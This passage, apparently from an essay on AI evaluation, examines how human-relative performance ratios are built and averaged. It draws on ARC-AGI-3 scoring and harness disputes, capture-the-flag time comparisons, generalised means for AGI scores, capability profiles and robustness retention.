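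At launch ARC Prize set the humans' 100% beside AI scores below 1%, which momom2 called "basically p-hacking", meaning the designers chose their measures to get the result. The two figures do measure different things, since the human figure pools a group's successes and the AI figure scores a single system's efficiency. But the gap was real, since the best model at launch scored less than a hundredth of even the human average of 48%, although it was playing harder games.

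### The April 2026 rescoring

At launch, the baseline for a level was the second-best person's action count, and the cap was 100%. In April 2026, ARC Prize changed the baseline to the median and the cap to 115%. It had found a level where one unlucky early choice made the lowest action count impossible to achieve, and that a player could easily beat the baseline on every level but one and still score below 100%.

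ARC Prize puts the net effect at about half a percentage point for both people and AI. That is small for a person who scores 48%, but it is more than the best model scored at launch. *ARC-AGI-3* reports launch scores of 0.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 0.26% for GPT-5.4, 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.00% for Grok 4.20.

The new rule could therefore have changed which model led. The median person never uses fewer actions than the second-best person, so the new baseline and the higher cap could only raise a run's score or leave it unchanged. If the baselines rose by 20% on the levels GPT-5.4 had completed and stayed the same on those Gemini had completed, GPT-5.4 would have moved ahead. But ARC Prize gives only the overall effect, which doesn't show whether the order changed. Comparing scores before and after the change wouldn't isolate the rule's effect either, because ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI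 Toolkit Changelog* (2026) lists new versions of 15 of the 25 public games on the same day, and the private games may have changed as well.

The launch scores were also so low that small differences in play separated the models. Gemini's lead over GPT-5.4, for example, was worth little more than one tutorial level. In a game with six levels, completing only the tutorial at human pace earns 1/21 of that game's points, which adds 0.09 percentage points to the total score over 55 games.

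The change of baseline made no difference for levels that only two or three people completed, because the median under ARC Prize's rule is then the second-best person. In five of the 25 public games, no more than three people reached the end, so the baseline for the last level, which has the most weight, was the same under both rules.

### From below 1% to 100%

Progress was slow at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Scores then rose from under 8% to nearly 100% within a few months.

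| Date in 2026 | Model | Official score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

The October and November scores come from ARC Prize's *Results* and are probably comparable with Astra's 99.9% rather than its 62.7%. Other models are still far behind. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

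ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in one configuration Astra also used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. A system that uses half as many actions as people has a ratio of 2, which would be 4 after squaring, but the cap reduces it to 1.15, and no game can score more than 100%. The metric therefore can't measure how far a system is above human level, as momom2 had complained.

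ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. A low score therefore reflects how many levels the model completed more than how efficiently it played them. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even on games they solved. It considers Astra's result a major milestone but doesn't claim that the model is artificial general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world.

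### One model, two harnesses

Astra's two scores come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that supplies a model's prompts, tools and memory during a test. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and requires the model to write down any information it needs to keep from one action to the next. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features the model's developer offers customers. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and condenses long histories.

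| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and reasoning effort set to none than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra's score is almost 13 times Sol's in that comparison, but 8 times Sol's when both models use the same harness.

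ARC Prize originally rejected all special harnesses because it wanted to measure the intelligence of the model, not that of the engineers around it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports Chollet's argument that if ordinary people can handle a new task without instructions, a truly general AI shouldn't need hand-written strategies for it.

Researchers built harnesses using three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and ARC Prize then tested them on the full public set. On a variant of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On bp35, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that the model could see and control the games well enough, and that engineered harnesses don't carry over from familiar games to new ones. The results support the first conclusion better than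 the second, because tr87 and bp35 were both new to the harness, and it worked on one of them.

OpenAI objected in July 2026 that the official harness lowered models' scores. The harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again at each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves instead of deleting them, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI was defending its own product, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra also showed a large effect.

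The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet responded by accepting general settings available to every customer, while still ruling out harnesses made for the benchmark. ARC Prize now publishes scores for both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. It argues that the Standard harness is best for comparing models because they all get the same interface. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because a person who has worked out a rule doesn't normally lose that reasoning after the next key press.

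Harnesses that let a model write and run programs go further than this, and ARC Prize points out that its human testers had no such tools. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists scores from 5.2% to 100% on the public games, most of them reported by the harnesses' makers. ARC Prize doesn't accept public-game scores as evidence of general intelligence. To show why, it released its own harness, which scores 100% by replaying human solutions.

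### Uncounted thinking

*Schema* (Zeng, Wang et al., 2026) shows how much a system can gain from computation that the metric ignores. Its harness has the model write a program that predicts what each action will do, and checks the program against every move made so far. The model can then search for a plan by trying thousands of moves in the program, which uses no actions in the real game. As soon as a prediction fails, the harness stops the plan so that the model can correct the program.

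With this harness, Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% on the public games and used 57% as many actions as humans. The same model scored 58.7% with Claude Code, a general programming harness. Zeng and colleagues also tested Schema with individual parts removed, using another model, Claude Opus 4.8. On one level of ls20, the full version took 65 actions, while the version without the planning tool took 233, even though its program had correctly predicted every move up to that point. Most of the saving therefore came from the planning tool's search. A low action count can reflect a lot of calculation between moves as well as fast learning.

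The human testers cost far less than the AI system. ARC Prize paid them about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses, while Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each. If people solve 42% of the games they try, as they did on the public set, each solved game costs about $35 including the bonus. The ratio of human to AI cost is then about 0.1, so Astra cost about ten times as much as people while using about half as many actions. People would probably solve fewer of the harder private games, which would narrow the cost gap. ARC Prize also estimates that the energy a tester's brain uses per game would cost well under a cent as electricity, but this isn't comparable to the commercial price of AI, which covers much more than electricity.

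Action counts also don't show what a player has learned. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, point out that someone who keeps pushing an object may be running an experiment, carrying out a plan or sticking to a mistaken belief. They recorded 64 people thinking aloud during 144 successful runs of the public games and compared these recordings with published records from AI systems. People explored without a definite hypothesis more often than the AI systems did. Half of the human runs included rough descriptions of a rule, such as an enemy that "follows" the player, compared with 14% of successful runs by three kinds of AI harness. Both people and AI systems drew on games they already knew, although ARC Prize had tried to avoid resemblances to existing games. One AI system compared a game to peg solitaire, and another recognised something like the electronic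 puzzle Lights Out.

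## How the ratio changes by domain and what an average hides

An AI system can be hundreds of times as fast as people at one kind of work and slower than people at another. Combining the speed ratios into a single number requires choosing how to average them, and reasonable choices can give very different answers.

### Time ratios in security contests

Computer security specialists practise in "capture the flag" contests, where players solve each challenge by finding a short piece of hidden text, the flag. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *CAI*, compared AI and human times on 54 of these challenges. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the AI tool they tested, also called CAI. The results date from April 2025, and the models are far too old to show what AI can do today. The results are still a good example of averaging, because the paper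 gives the times behind the ratios.

The researchers report that CAI was 11 times as fast as people overall.

| Category | AI hours | Human hours | Time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forensics | 0.12 | 112.6 | 938 |
| Reverse engineering | 0.15 | 116.3 | 774 |
| Robotics | 0.11 | 84.0 | 741 |
| Web | 0.16 | 8.7 | 56 |
| Miscellaneous | 0.46 | 10.7 | 23 |
| Program exploitation | 27.6 | 21.5 | 0.77 |
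| Cryptography | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.47 |
| Total | 31.3 | 355.0 | 11 |

The overall ratio of 11 is the total human time divided by the total AI time, and no category has a ratio close to it. Other ways of combining the seven ratios give results from 2 to 362.

| Method | Result | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 362 | The AI system spends equal time on each category |
| Median | 56 | Someone wants the middle category |
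| Geometric mean | 43 | A tenfold lead should cancel a tenfold deficit |
| Total human time / total AI time | 11 | Someone does every challenge once |
| Harmonic mean | 2 | People currently spend equal time on each category |

The geometric mean is the seventh root of the product of the seven ratios. The harmonic mean is the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals.

The highest and lowest figures differ because they describe different workloads. If the AI system works for one hour in each of the seven categories, it completes about 2,534 hours of human work, or 362 for each hour it works. If a team of people spends one hour on each category instead, the AI system would need about 3.5 hours to do the same work, so it would be only twice as fast. It would spend nearly all of that time on cryptography and program exploitation. For a manager who wants to speed up a team's existing work,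 the relevant figure is 2.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also grouped the same challenges by difficulty. The time ratio was 799 for "very easy" challenges, 0.98 for "easy", about 12 for "medium", 0.91 for "hard" and 0.65 for "insane". The median of these five ratios is 0.98 and their geometric mean is 5.6, compared with 56 and 43 for the seven categories. The ratio of the totals is 11 either way, because it doesn't depend on how the challenges are grouped.

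### Three puzzles and most of the human time

A few very long times can dominate the ratio of totals. One reverse-engineering puzzle rated "very easy" took the AI system 19 seconds and the fastest person 417,540 seconds, or nearly five days. Without that puzzle, the ratio for reverse engineering falls from 774 to 2.4. Two "very easy" forensics puzzles have human times of just over 55 hours, and without them the ratio for forensics falls from 938 to 21.

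The three times come from Hack The Box, a training website, and record when somebody first solved each puzzle. The best person is unlikely to have needed days of work for a very easy puzzle. The two forensics times also differ by only one minute, which suggests that the clock ran for two days while few or no people were trying. The human time for robotics is exactly 84 hours, so it may be an estimate.

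The three puzzles make up 64% of all the human time in the study. Leaving them out cuts the overall ratio from 11 to 4.1, and leaving out robotics as well cuts it to 1.4. The study's cost ratio of 156 has the same problem, because it is calculated at $48.54 for every hour of elapsed human time. At that rate, the five-day puzzle alone cost more than $5,600.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge part of this. Besides single puzzles, Hack The Box offers "machines", complete computer systems that take many steps to get into. The researchers consider the machines a more realistic test because people compete on them much harder. CAI was about 347 times as fast as the fastest people on 18 puzzles, but only 0.6 times as fast on 11 machines, and it won on one of them.

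The choice of competitors affected both sides of the ratio. For each challenge, the researchers took the AI time from the best combination of model and setup, and the human time from the best person. A user who had to pick one model in advance would get slower AI times, and an average player would be slower than the best person. These effects push the ratio in opposite directions and may not cancel out. People also helped the AI system on some challenges.

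A time ratio can also make a weaker model look faster if it leaves out the challenges the model failed. In a separate comparison of seven models on 23 challenges, the researchers counted only the time each model took on the challenges it solved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved four challenges in program exploitation and had a time ratio of 11. Qwen2.5 14B, a much smaller model, solved only one and had a ratio of 47.

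### Live contests with a shared clock

A live contest removes much of the doubt about human times, because everyone starts together and has a reason to hurry. Palisade Research ran one in March 2025, with 20 challenges in cryptography and reverse engineering. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, report that four of the seven AI agents solved 19 challenges, but the top human teams solved them about as quickly. Members of those teams attributed their speed to years of experience with similar problems.

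CAI did best of the AI agents and finished 20th among 403 registered teams. So in reverse engineering, it was no faster than the best human teams, despite its published time ratio of 774. Most of the AI agents beat most of the human teams, however, so a ratio against the typical human team would have been well above 1.

The organisers had chosen challenges that suited AI agents, all of which could be solved without connecting to other computers. Later that month CAI entered Cyber Apocalypse, a broader contest with 62 challenges and 8,129 teams, and finished 859th after solving 20. Its developers had switched it off after three hours, when it was in 22nd place, while the human teams kept playing for days. The final ranking therefore reflects differences in playing time as well as ability.

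AI agents did better in a more recent university contest, although the results aren't directly comparable. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) ran twelve combinations of agent software and model on the 17 new challenges that human teams were attempting over 24 hours. The best combination scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams. It needed about a fifth of the cumulative running time and cost $96 in model fees.

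This doesn't mean that AI agents are five times as fast as people, because the human teams could use an AI assistant, and choosing the best of twelve combinations favours the AI side. Tang and colleagues also found that the challenges that were hard for people were not always hard for the agents, while some that needed a lot of interaction with a running system were hard for the agents but manageable for people. A different mix of challenges could therefore have raised or lowered the agents' average.

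### How averaging can reverse a ranking

The choice of human baseline can change which of two AI systems has the higher average ratio, even if neither system's scores change. Suppose system A scores 10 on one task and 40 on another, while system B scores 20 and 22.

| Human scores | A's ratios | A's mean | B's ratios | B's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 40 | 1 and 1 | 1.00 | 2 and 0.55 | 1.28 |
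| 40 and 10 | 0.25 and 4 | 2.13 | 0.5 and 2.2 | 1.35 |

B leads with the first pair of human scores, and A leads with the second. To see why, call the system's scores x₁ and x₂ and the human scores h₁ and h₂. The average ratio is

(x₁/h₁ + x₂/h₂) / 2

Dividing by the human score gives more weight to tasks on which people do badly. B is 10 points ahead on the first task and 18 points behind on the second, so it has the higher average ratio whenever 10/h₁ is greater than 18/h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the human scores on the two tasks. This happens when people score more than 1.8 times as much on the second task as on the first.

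When two systems each do better than the other on at least one task, either can come out ahead on average, depending on the human baseline. A system that does better on every task stays ahead whatever the baseline.

In the Atari comparisons, replacing the games tester's scores with world records changes how much each game counts in the average, and so can change which program comes first. In *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020) call this dependence on the reference scores a critical flaw of performance ratios, citing a 1986 paper by Fleming and Wallace.

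The geometric mean avoids the problem. For two tasks it is

√(x₁/h₁ × x₂/h₂) = √(x₁ × x₂) / √(h₁ × h₂)

The human scores now appear only in the last term, which is the same for both systems, so they can't affect the ranking. In the example, A's geometric mean is 1 and B's is √(440/400), or about 1.05, with either baseline.

### What the geometric mean doesn't fix

A stable ranking isn't necessarily a good one, because the geometric mean still depends on where each task's scale starts. If the designers of the first task gave every player 10 extra points, A would score 20 and 40 on the two tasks, and B would score 30 and 22. A would then lead by 10%, although neither system had improved.

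The ranking also depends on which tasks are in the set. If the designers add a near copy of the second task, on which A again scores 40 and B scores 22, A takes the lead. Collections of tests often include slight variations on one problem, which gives that problem extra weight. A geometric mean also can't account for each task's importance unless someone supplies the weights, as the Turing Ratio's designers did for task breadth.

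A single ratio of zero makes the geometric mean zero, and negative ratios, such as the one for the Atari game *Boxing*, can leave it without a meaningful value.

Jordan and colleagues add that a ratio doesn't reflect how much harder some gains in score are than others. They suggest replacing scores with "performance percentiles". For each task, researchers run all the algorithms many times and pool the results. A score's percentile is the share of the pooled results that it equals or beats, though some algorithms may count for more than others. If many runs get stuck just below a certain score, getting past it raises the percentile a lot.

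Jordan and colleagues set the weights by imagining a game between two players. One picks an algorithm and tries to get a high overall score. The other picks the task and the comparison algorithm, and tries to keep the score low. This stops an algorithm from scoring well merely because the test contains many versions of its best task. But the percentiles compare algorithms with each other rather than with people, and adding a new algorithm can change every algorithm's results.

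### Medians and interquartile means

When a few ratios are extremely high, researchers can limit their effect by using a median or an interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the ratios. The 18 Hack The Box puzzles show how much difference this makes.

| Summary of the 18 time ratios | Result |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1,618 |
| Total human time / total AI time | 347 |
| Geometric mean | 14 |
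| Interquartile mean | 12 |
| Median | 4.5 |

A quarter of 18 is 4.5, so the interquartile mean here drops four ratios at each end and gives half weight to the next. If the five-day puzzle had taken people fifty days, the arithmetic mean would have risen to about 12,600, but the median and interquartile mean would have stayed the same. The interquartile mean usually varies less than the median from one sample of tasks to another, because it uses half of the values rather than only the middle one or two.

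Both measures are as insensitive to very bad results as to very good ones. If CAI had been 100 times slower on the four puzzles where it did worst relative to people, the geometric mean would have fallen from 14 to 5, but the median and interquartile mean would not have changed. These measures therefore leave out the results that matter most for a tool that mustn't fail badly at anything.

Medians don't prevent ranking reversals either. The median of two numbers is their arithmetic mean, so systems A and B still swap places.

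### Should a strength make up for a weakness?

In most averages, a high score in one area can offset a low score in another. This may be reasonable for a firm that adds up the hours it saves, but it is more controversial when the average is supposed to measure general intelligence.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this standard into ten abilities based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used model of human intelligence built from a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10% of the total, and 100% means AGI. The total works like an average of capped performance ratios, because a system gets no extra credit for exceeding the human standard in any ability.

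| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80% | 90% |
| Reading and writing | 60% | 100% |
| Mathematics | 40% | 100% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 70% |
| Working memory | 20% | 40% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40% | 40% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 40% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 60% |
| Speed | 30% | 30% |
| Average | 27% | 57% |

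GPT-5 gets more than half of the total score despite scoring zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information. Fourati (2025) objects in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that a system can't be generally intelligent if it completely lacks an essential ability, however good it is at mathematics. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, but the argument about how to average its scores applies to any system with uneven abilities.

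Fourati replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages called generalised means. For n abilities with scores s₁ to sₙ, the formula is

generalised mean = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The number p sets how much strengths can make up for weaknesses. With p = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean, and as p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean. With p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down sharply. As p falls further, the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati averages the results over all values of p between −1 and 1.

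| Average | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's overall score | 7% | 24% |

Fourati uses a total of 58% for GPT-5, one point more than Hendrycks and colleagues' figure. The choice of average makes a far larger difference, since it determines whether GPT-5 is more than halfway to AGI or less than a quarter of the way there.

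The main argument for the stricter score is that abilities depend on each other. People with poor working memory also tend to find reasoning harder, and a machine's weakest part can limit everything it does. Fourati adds that two versions of GPT-5 scored 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to the model's 24% than to its 58%. This is weak evidence because a percentage on one set of puzzles has no fixed relation to a percentage of general intelligence.

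Fourati's method also has a problem with zeros. A score of zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces it with one millionth. Using one thousandth instead would roughly double GPT-5's geometric mean to just over 30% and raise its overall score by about five percentage points, even though no memory test is precise enough to distinguish the two values.

The same sensitivity means a small improvement can greatly raise the geometric mean. Fourati considers an imaginary successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on long-term memory storage and the same as GPT-5 on everything else. Its arithmetic mean would be only three points higher than GPT-5's, but its geometric mean would be about 55% instead of 16%. That jump will seem reasonable to someone who thinks memory was holding back the whole system, but not to someone who thinks the other nine abilities were already useful.

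Evidence about people can't settle the matter, because human abilities tend to go together and a machine's may not. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* notes that AI abilities "aren't bundled in the same way", so an IQ test may mean something different for a machine. This casts doubt on both Fourati's argument from human psychology and the use of a human test battery to define AGI. Some weaknesses are also easier to make up for in a machine than in a person. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did far better on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that kept its earlier reasoning.

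Choosing how to average scores is easier for a purchaser than for a theorist, because the purchaser can base the choice on the job. If the job requires every one of several abilities, as translation requires both languages, it makes sense to use an average that penalizes low scores more heavily or to set a minimum score for each ability. If the firm can give each task to whichever worker or system does it best, strength in one area can make up for weakness in another.

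### The case for a single number

Hendrycks and colleagues want a single score partly because people keep changing what they mean by AGI. When AI systems master a task that once seemed to require human intelligence, critics move on to another. A fixed scale lets people track progress from one model to the next and see how much is left. The rise from 27% to 57% is also easier to remember and report than ten separate changes.

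A single number can also rank systems reliably in some cases. GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities and higher on seven, so no choice of weights can put GPT-4 ahead. Hendrycks and Fourati agree that GPT-5 is closer to AGI than GPT-4, though they disagree about how close it is.

Many decisions also require some kind of aggregate. A school that can afford only one AI system has to weigh each option's strengths against its weaknesses, whether or not anyone publishes an average. A published formula at least lets other people see the weights and argue about them. For example, people can criticize the extra weight ARC-AGI-3 gives to later levels because ARC Prize states it.

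### Capability profiles

A profile, which gives a separate result for each ability or kind of task, can be very useful to anyone who can divide up the work. In the security example, a team that gave the AI system one human hour's worth of work from each of the seven categories would wait 3.5 hours. If people kept cryptography and program exploitation, the two categories where they were faster, all the work would take about 2.1 hours. This division raises the ratio from 2 to 3.4 with the same people and the same AI system, and the team could not have worked it out from the single figure of 11.

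José Hernández-Orallo and his co-authors argued in *Science* in 2023 that aggregate metrics and a lack of access to detailed results limit people's understanding of AI. In a 2026 *Science* article, Hernández-Orallo and others argue, according to CHIA's summary, that evaluators should ask whether a system has the right capabilities, behaviours, strengths and weaknesses for a particular role. This would replace the idea of a single scale leading to human level and beyond, since different systems may suit different jobs.

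Hernández-Orallo also helped to develop a current method for making such profiles, called ADeLe. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) first described it as a preprint, and *Nature* published the work in 2026. ADeLe rates both tasks and AI systems on 18 scales, which cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, areas of knowledge such as natural science, and other sources of difficulty such as the amount of material in a question. A language model follows written instructions to rate each question's demand on each scale from 0, meaning none, to 5 or more, and the researchers check a sample against human ratings.

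Microsoft's *ADeLe* applied 18 scales of demand to 16,108 questions from existing tests and gave the questions to 15 language models. A model's level on each scale is the level of demand at which it has a 50% chance of success, and the 18 levels together make up its profile.

Zhou and colleagues give an example of how a profile can predict failure. Suppose a system has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 in four abilities, and a question demands levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0 in the same abilities. The system will probably fail, because the question demands level 4 in the second ability and the system has only level 2. The averages alone would suggest that it will succeed, because its average level is 2.25 and the question's average demand is only 1.25.

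Profiles can also explain why a model's test scores differ. Microsoft reports that the same model can score above 90% on one test of "reasoning" and below 15% on another, because one requires basic problem-solving and the other combines advanced logic with specialist knowledge. Some questions are hard only because they are long. If a model gets a simple sum right 95% of the time, it has about a 60% chance of getting ten such sums right in a row. ADeLe records length separately, so errors caused by length don't count as a weakness at arithmetic.

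For models such as GPT-4o, the method predicted success or failure on new tasks with about 88% accuracy and outperformed several other prediction methods. How impressive this is depends on the model's success rate, since always predicting success would be right 80% of the time for a model that answers 80% of the questions correctly. The best predictions came from a separate program that learned from the ratings and past results, not from simply comparing the two profiles.

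Choosing the 18 scales requires judgement, as does choosing weights for an average. A scale can also hide differences. For example, a model at level 3 in natural science may know far more chemistry than biology. But if the profile shows that a system lacks an ability a job needs, the employer can look for a different system or give that part of the work to a person.

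## What a performance ratio says about robustness

A capability profile, like a single ratio, usually comes from one set of conditions. But people often expect a system that has reached "human level" to keep working when a customer words a request differently or a database lists its columns in another order, because a competent person would.

### From human level to robustness

The reasoning behind the expectation has four premises and a conclusion:

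1. The AI system performs as well as people on the tested tasks.
2. The tested tasks represent the conditions in which people will use the system.
3. People stay reliable across those conditions.
4. When conditions change, the system's performance declines no faster than people's.
5. Therefore the system is robust.

A ratio of 1 or more supports only the first premise. It can't show how typical the tasks are, or how the AI or the humans would perform under other conditions.

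The conclusion does not need the premise that the ratio supports. If people's performance barely falls when conditions change, and the system's falls no faster, then the system's performance barely falls either, whatever level it started from. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a survey of image-recognition methods, counts a model that does equally badly on familiar and new data as robust, on the grounds that robustness concerns only consistency. But a buyer who asks for a robust system presumably wants one that works well and keeps working well, and showing that requires all four premises.

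To show that the tasks represent real use, someone has to compare them with the job. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, a paper on the European Union's AI Act, argue that robustness depends on which aspect of performance should stay stable and which changes it should withstand, so testers have to specify both. For example, a video filter for children should let through as few harmful videos as possible, even if it blocks some harmless ones, while a shoplifting detector can raise some false alarms as long as it catches most thieves. A test of overall accuracy might not suit either system. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) also reports that the ranking of AI agents varies with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty and the judge. A tester can check for this by drawing several samples of tasks and seeing whether the ratio stays about the same.

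People sometimes become less reliable when conditions change, as drivers do when they are tired or drunk, and researchers can check this only by testing people under the changed conditions. If a change cuts people's score from 100 to 60, a system can lose 40% of its performance without declining faster than people do.

Comparing declines requires the most evidence because it takes four measurements, one of the system and one of people, both before and after the change.

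### Retention and relative retention

Retention is a person's or system's performance under changed conditions divided by their performance under the original ones. Relative retention is the AI system's retention divided by people's retention under the same change. Suppose people score 100 on a test and 95 after a change, while system A falls from 90 to 60 and system B from 45 to 43.

| | Original score | Changed score | Original ratio | Changed ratio | Retention | Relative retention |
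|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| System A | 90 | 60 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| System B | 45 | 43 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.96 | 1.01 |

System A starts close to human level and loses a third of its score. System B retains slightly more of its score than people do, but scores less than half as much as they do in both conditions. System A still outscores system B after its decline, so neither relative retention nor the ratio measures overall merit.

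Relative retention always equals the changed ratio divided by the original one. Call the system's scores A₁ before the change and A₂ after it, and the human scores H₁ and H₂. Then

relative retention = (A₂ / A₁) / (H₂ / H₁) = (A₂ × H₁) / (A₁ × H₂) = (A₂ / H₂) / (A₁ / H₁)

For system A, 0.63 divided by 0.90 gives 0.70, as in the table. Someone who has the performance ratio under both conditions can therefore work out relative retention without seeing any of the scores. Rearranging the formula gives

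changed ratio = original ratio × relative retention

so a system still matches people after a change if its relative retention is at least 1 divided by its original ratio. With an original ratio of 1.5 it needs a relative retention of 0.67 or more, and with a ratio of 10 it needs only 0.1. A high ratio therefore gives a system a margin, but nobody can tell whether the margin is wide enough without measuring the decline.

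Relative retention can also hide a large drop in performance. If a change halves both the system's score and people's, relative retention is 1 although neither the system nor people are robust to the change. Reporting the system's own retention as well helps show the drop.

The result also depends on the measure. Suppose a system's accuracy falls from 99% to 97% and people's falls from 99% to 98%. Relative retention is 0.99 when calculated from accuracy but 0.67 when calculated from errors, because the system's errors have tripled while people's have doubled.

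Relative retention is also more uncertain than a ratio of two scores because it is calculated from four. If each score in the first example has a standard error of 5% of its value and the errors are independent, the logarithm of relative retention has a standard error of about 0.10. The 95% interval for system A is then roughly 0.58 to 0.85, which is entirely below 1, so system A does lose more than people. The interval for system B is 0.83 to 1.22, which includes 1, so system B could be more or less robust than people.

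Real systems can differ in the same way as A and B. *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) tested programs that predict where road users will go next. One test used road layouts unlike those in the training data. The error at the end of the predicted path rose from 2.7 to 2.9 metres for a program called Wayformer, but fell from 8.0 to 7.7 metres for a deliberately naive program that ignored the map and all other traffic. The naive program has the better retention, at 1.05 against 0.93, but its error is more than twice as large. The unfamiliar roads were mostly long and straight, which probably suited the naive program.

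Navarro and colleagues write that a weak predictor may degrade little because it performed poorly to begin with. They therefore scored each program separately on the quality and the stability of its predictions, and the two rankings were nearly opposite. They had no human baseline, so their results give retention but not relative retention.

### People and image classifiers on new photographs

Some of the best-known evidence about people comes from image recognition. Researchers had tested classifiers, programs that name the object in a photograph, on the same collections of photographs for years. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes new test sets for two of these collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, meant to resemble the originals. The classifiers did worse on the new photographs, perhaps because they were too closely fitted to the old ones, or perhaps because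 the new ones were harder.

To find out, the researchers tested nine people on the CIFAR-10 photographs that were hardest for the classifiers, about 5% of each set (500 old photographs and 115 new ones). Four people did better on the old photographs and five did better on the new ones, and average accuracy was no lower on the new set. Nine is a small sample, and photographs that are hard for a classifier may not be hard for a person. Still, there was no sign that the new set was much harder for people.

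Shankar and colleagues compared people and classifiers on ImageNet in 2020. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) cites experimental evidence that people are about equally accurate on the original ImageNet test and its replacement. Human retention is therefore about 1, so a classifier's relative retention is about the same as its own retention.

Many robustness studies don't test people and assume that human performance stays the same when conditions change. That's reasonable once someone has tested people under the same change, but the result for new photographs doesn't show how people handle failed software tools or unfamiliar mazes. The classifiers in these studies are also long out of date.

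### People and AI agents on altered Atari games

The more recent *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* tested people and programs on the same Atari games, modified by overwriting values in the console's memory. Most of the more than 224 variations should make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. If a program does worse at a game that has become easier, added difficulty can't be the reason.

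The programs had learned only the original games, mostly from 200 million frames of play, and couldn't learn during the test. Each played each version 30 times. The human study covered 15 games. The researchers recruited people online without selecting for gaming skill and kept the results of 128. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and one variation for 15 minutes each.

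People's scores rose on 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly on *Bank Heist*, where the variation added police cars that chase the player, and more clearly on *Ms. Pac-Man*, where it changed the maze. The programs mostly did much worse. IMPALA, which was the most robust of those that learn directly from the screen image, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games.

The table gives five results for DQN, calculated from the published scores after subtracting the random-play score on each version. The performance ratios compare DQN with the people in the study, who were much weaker players than DeepMind's professional tester.

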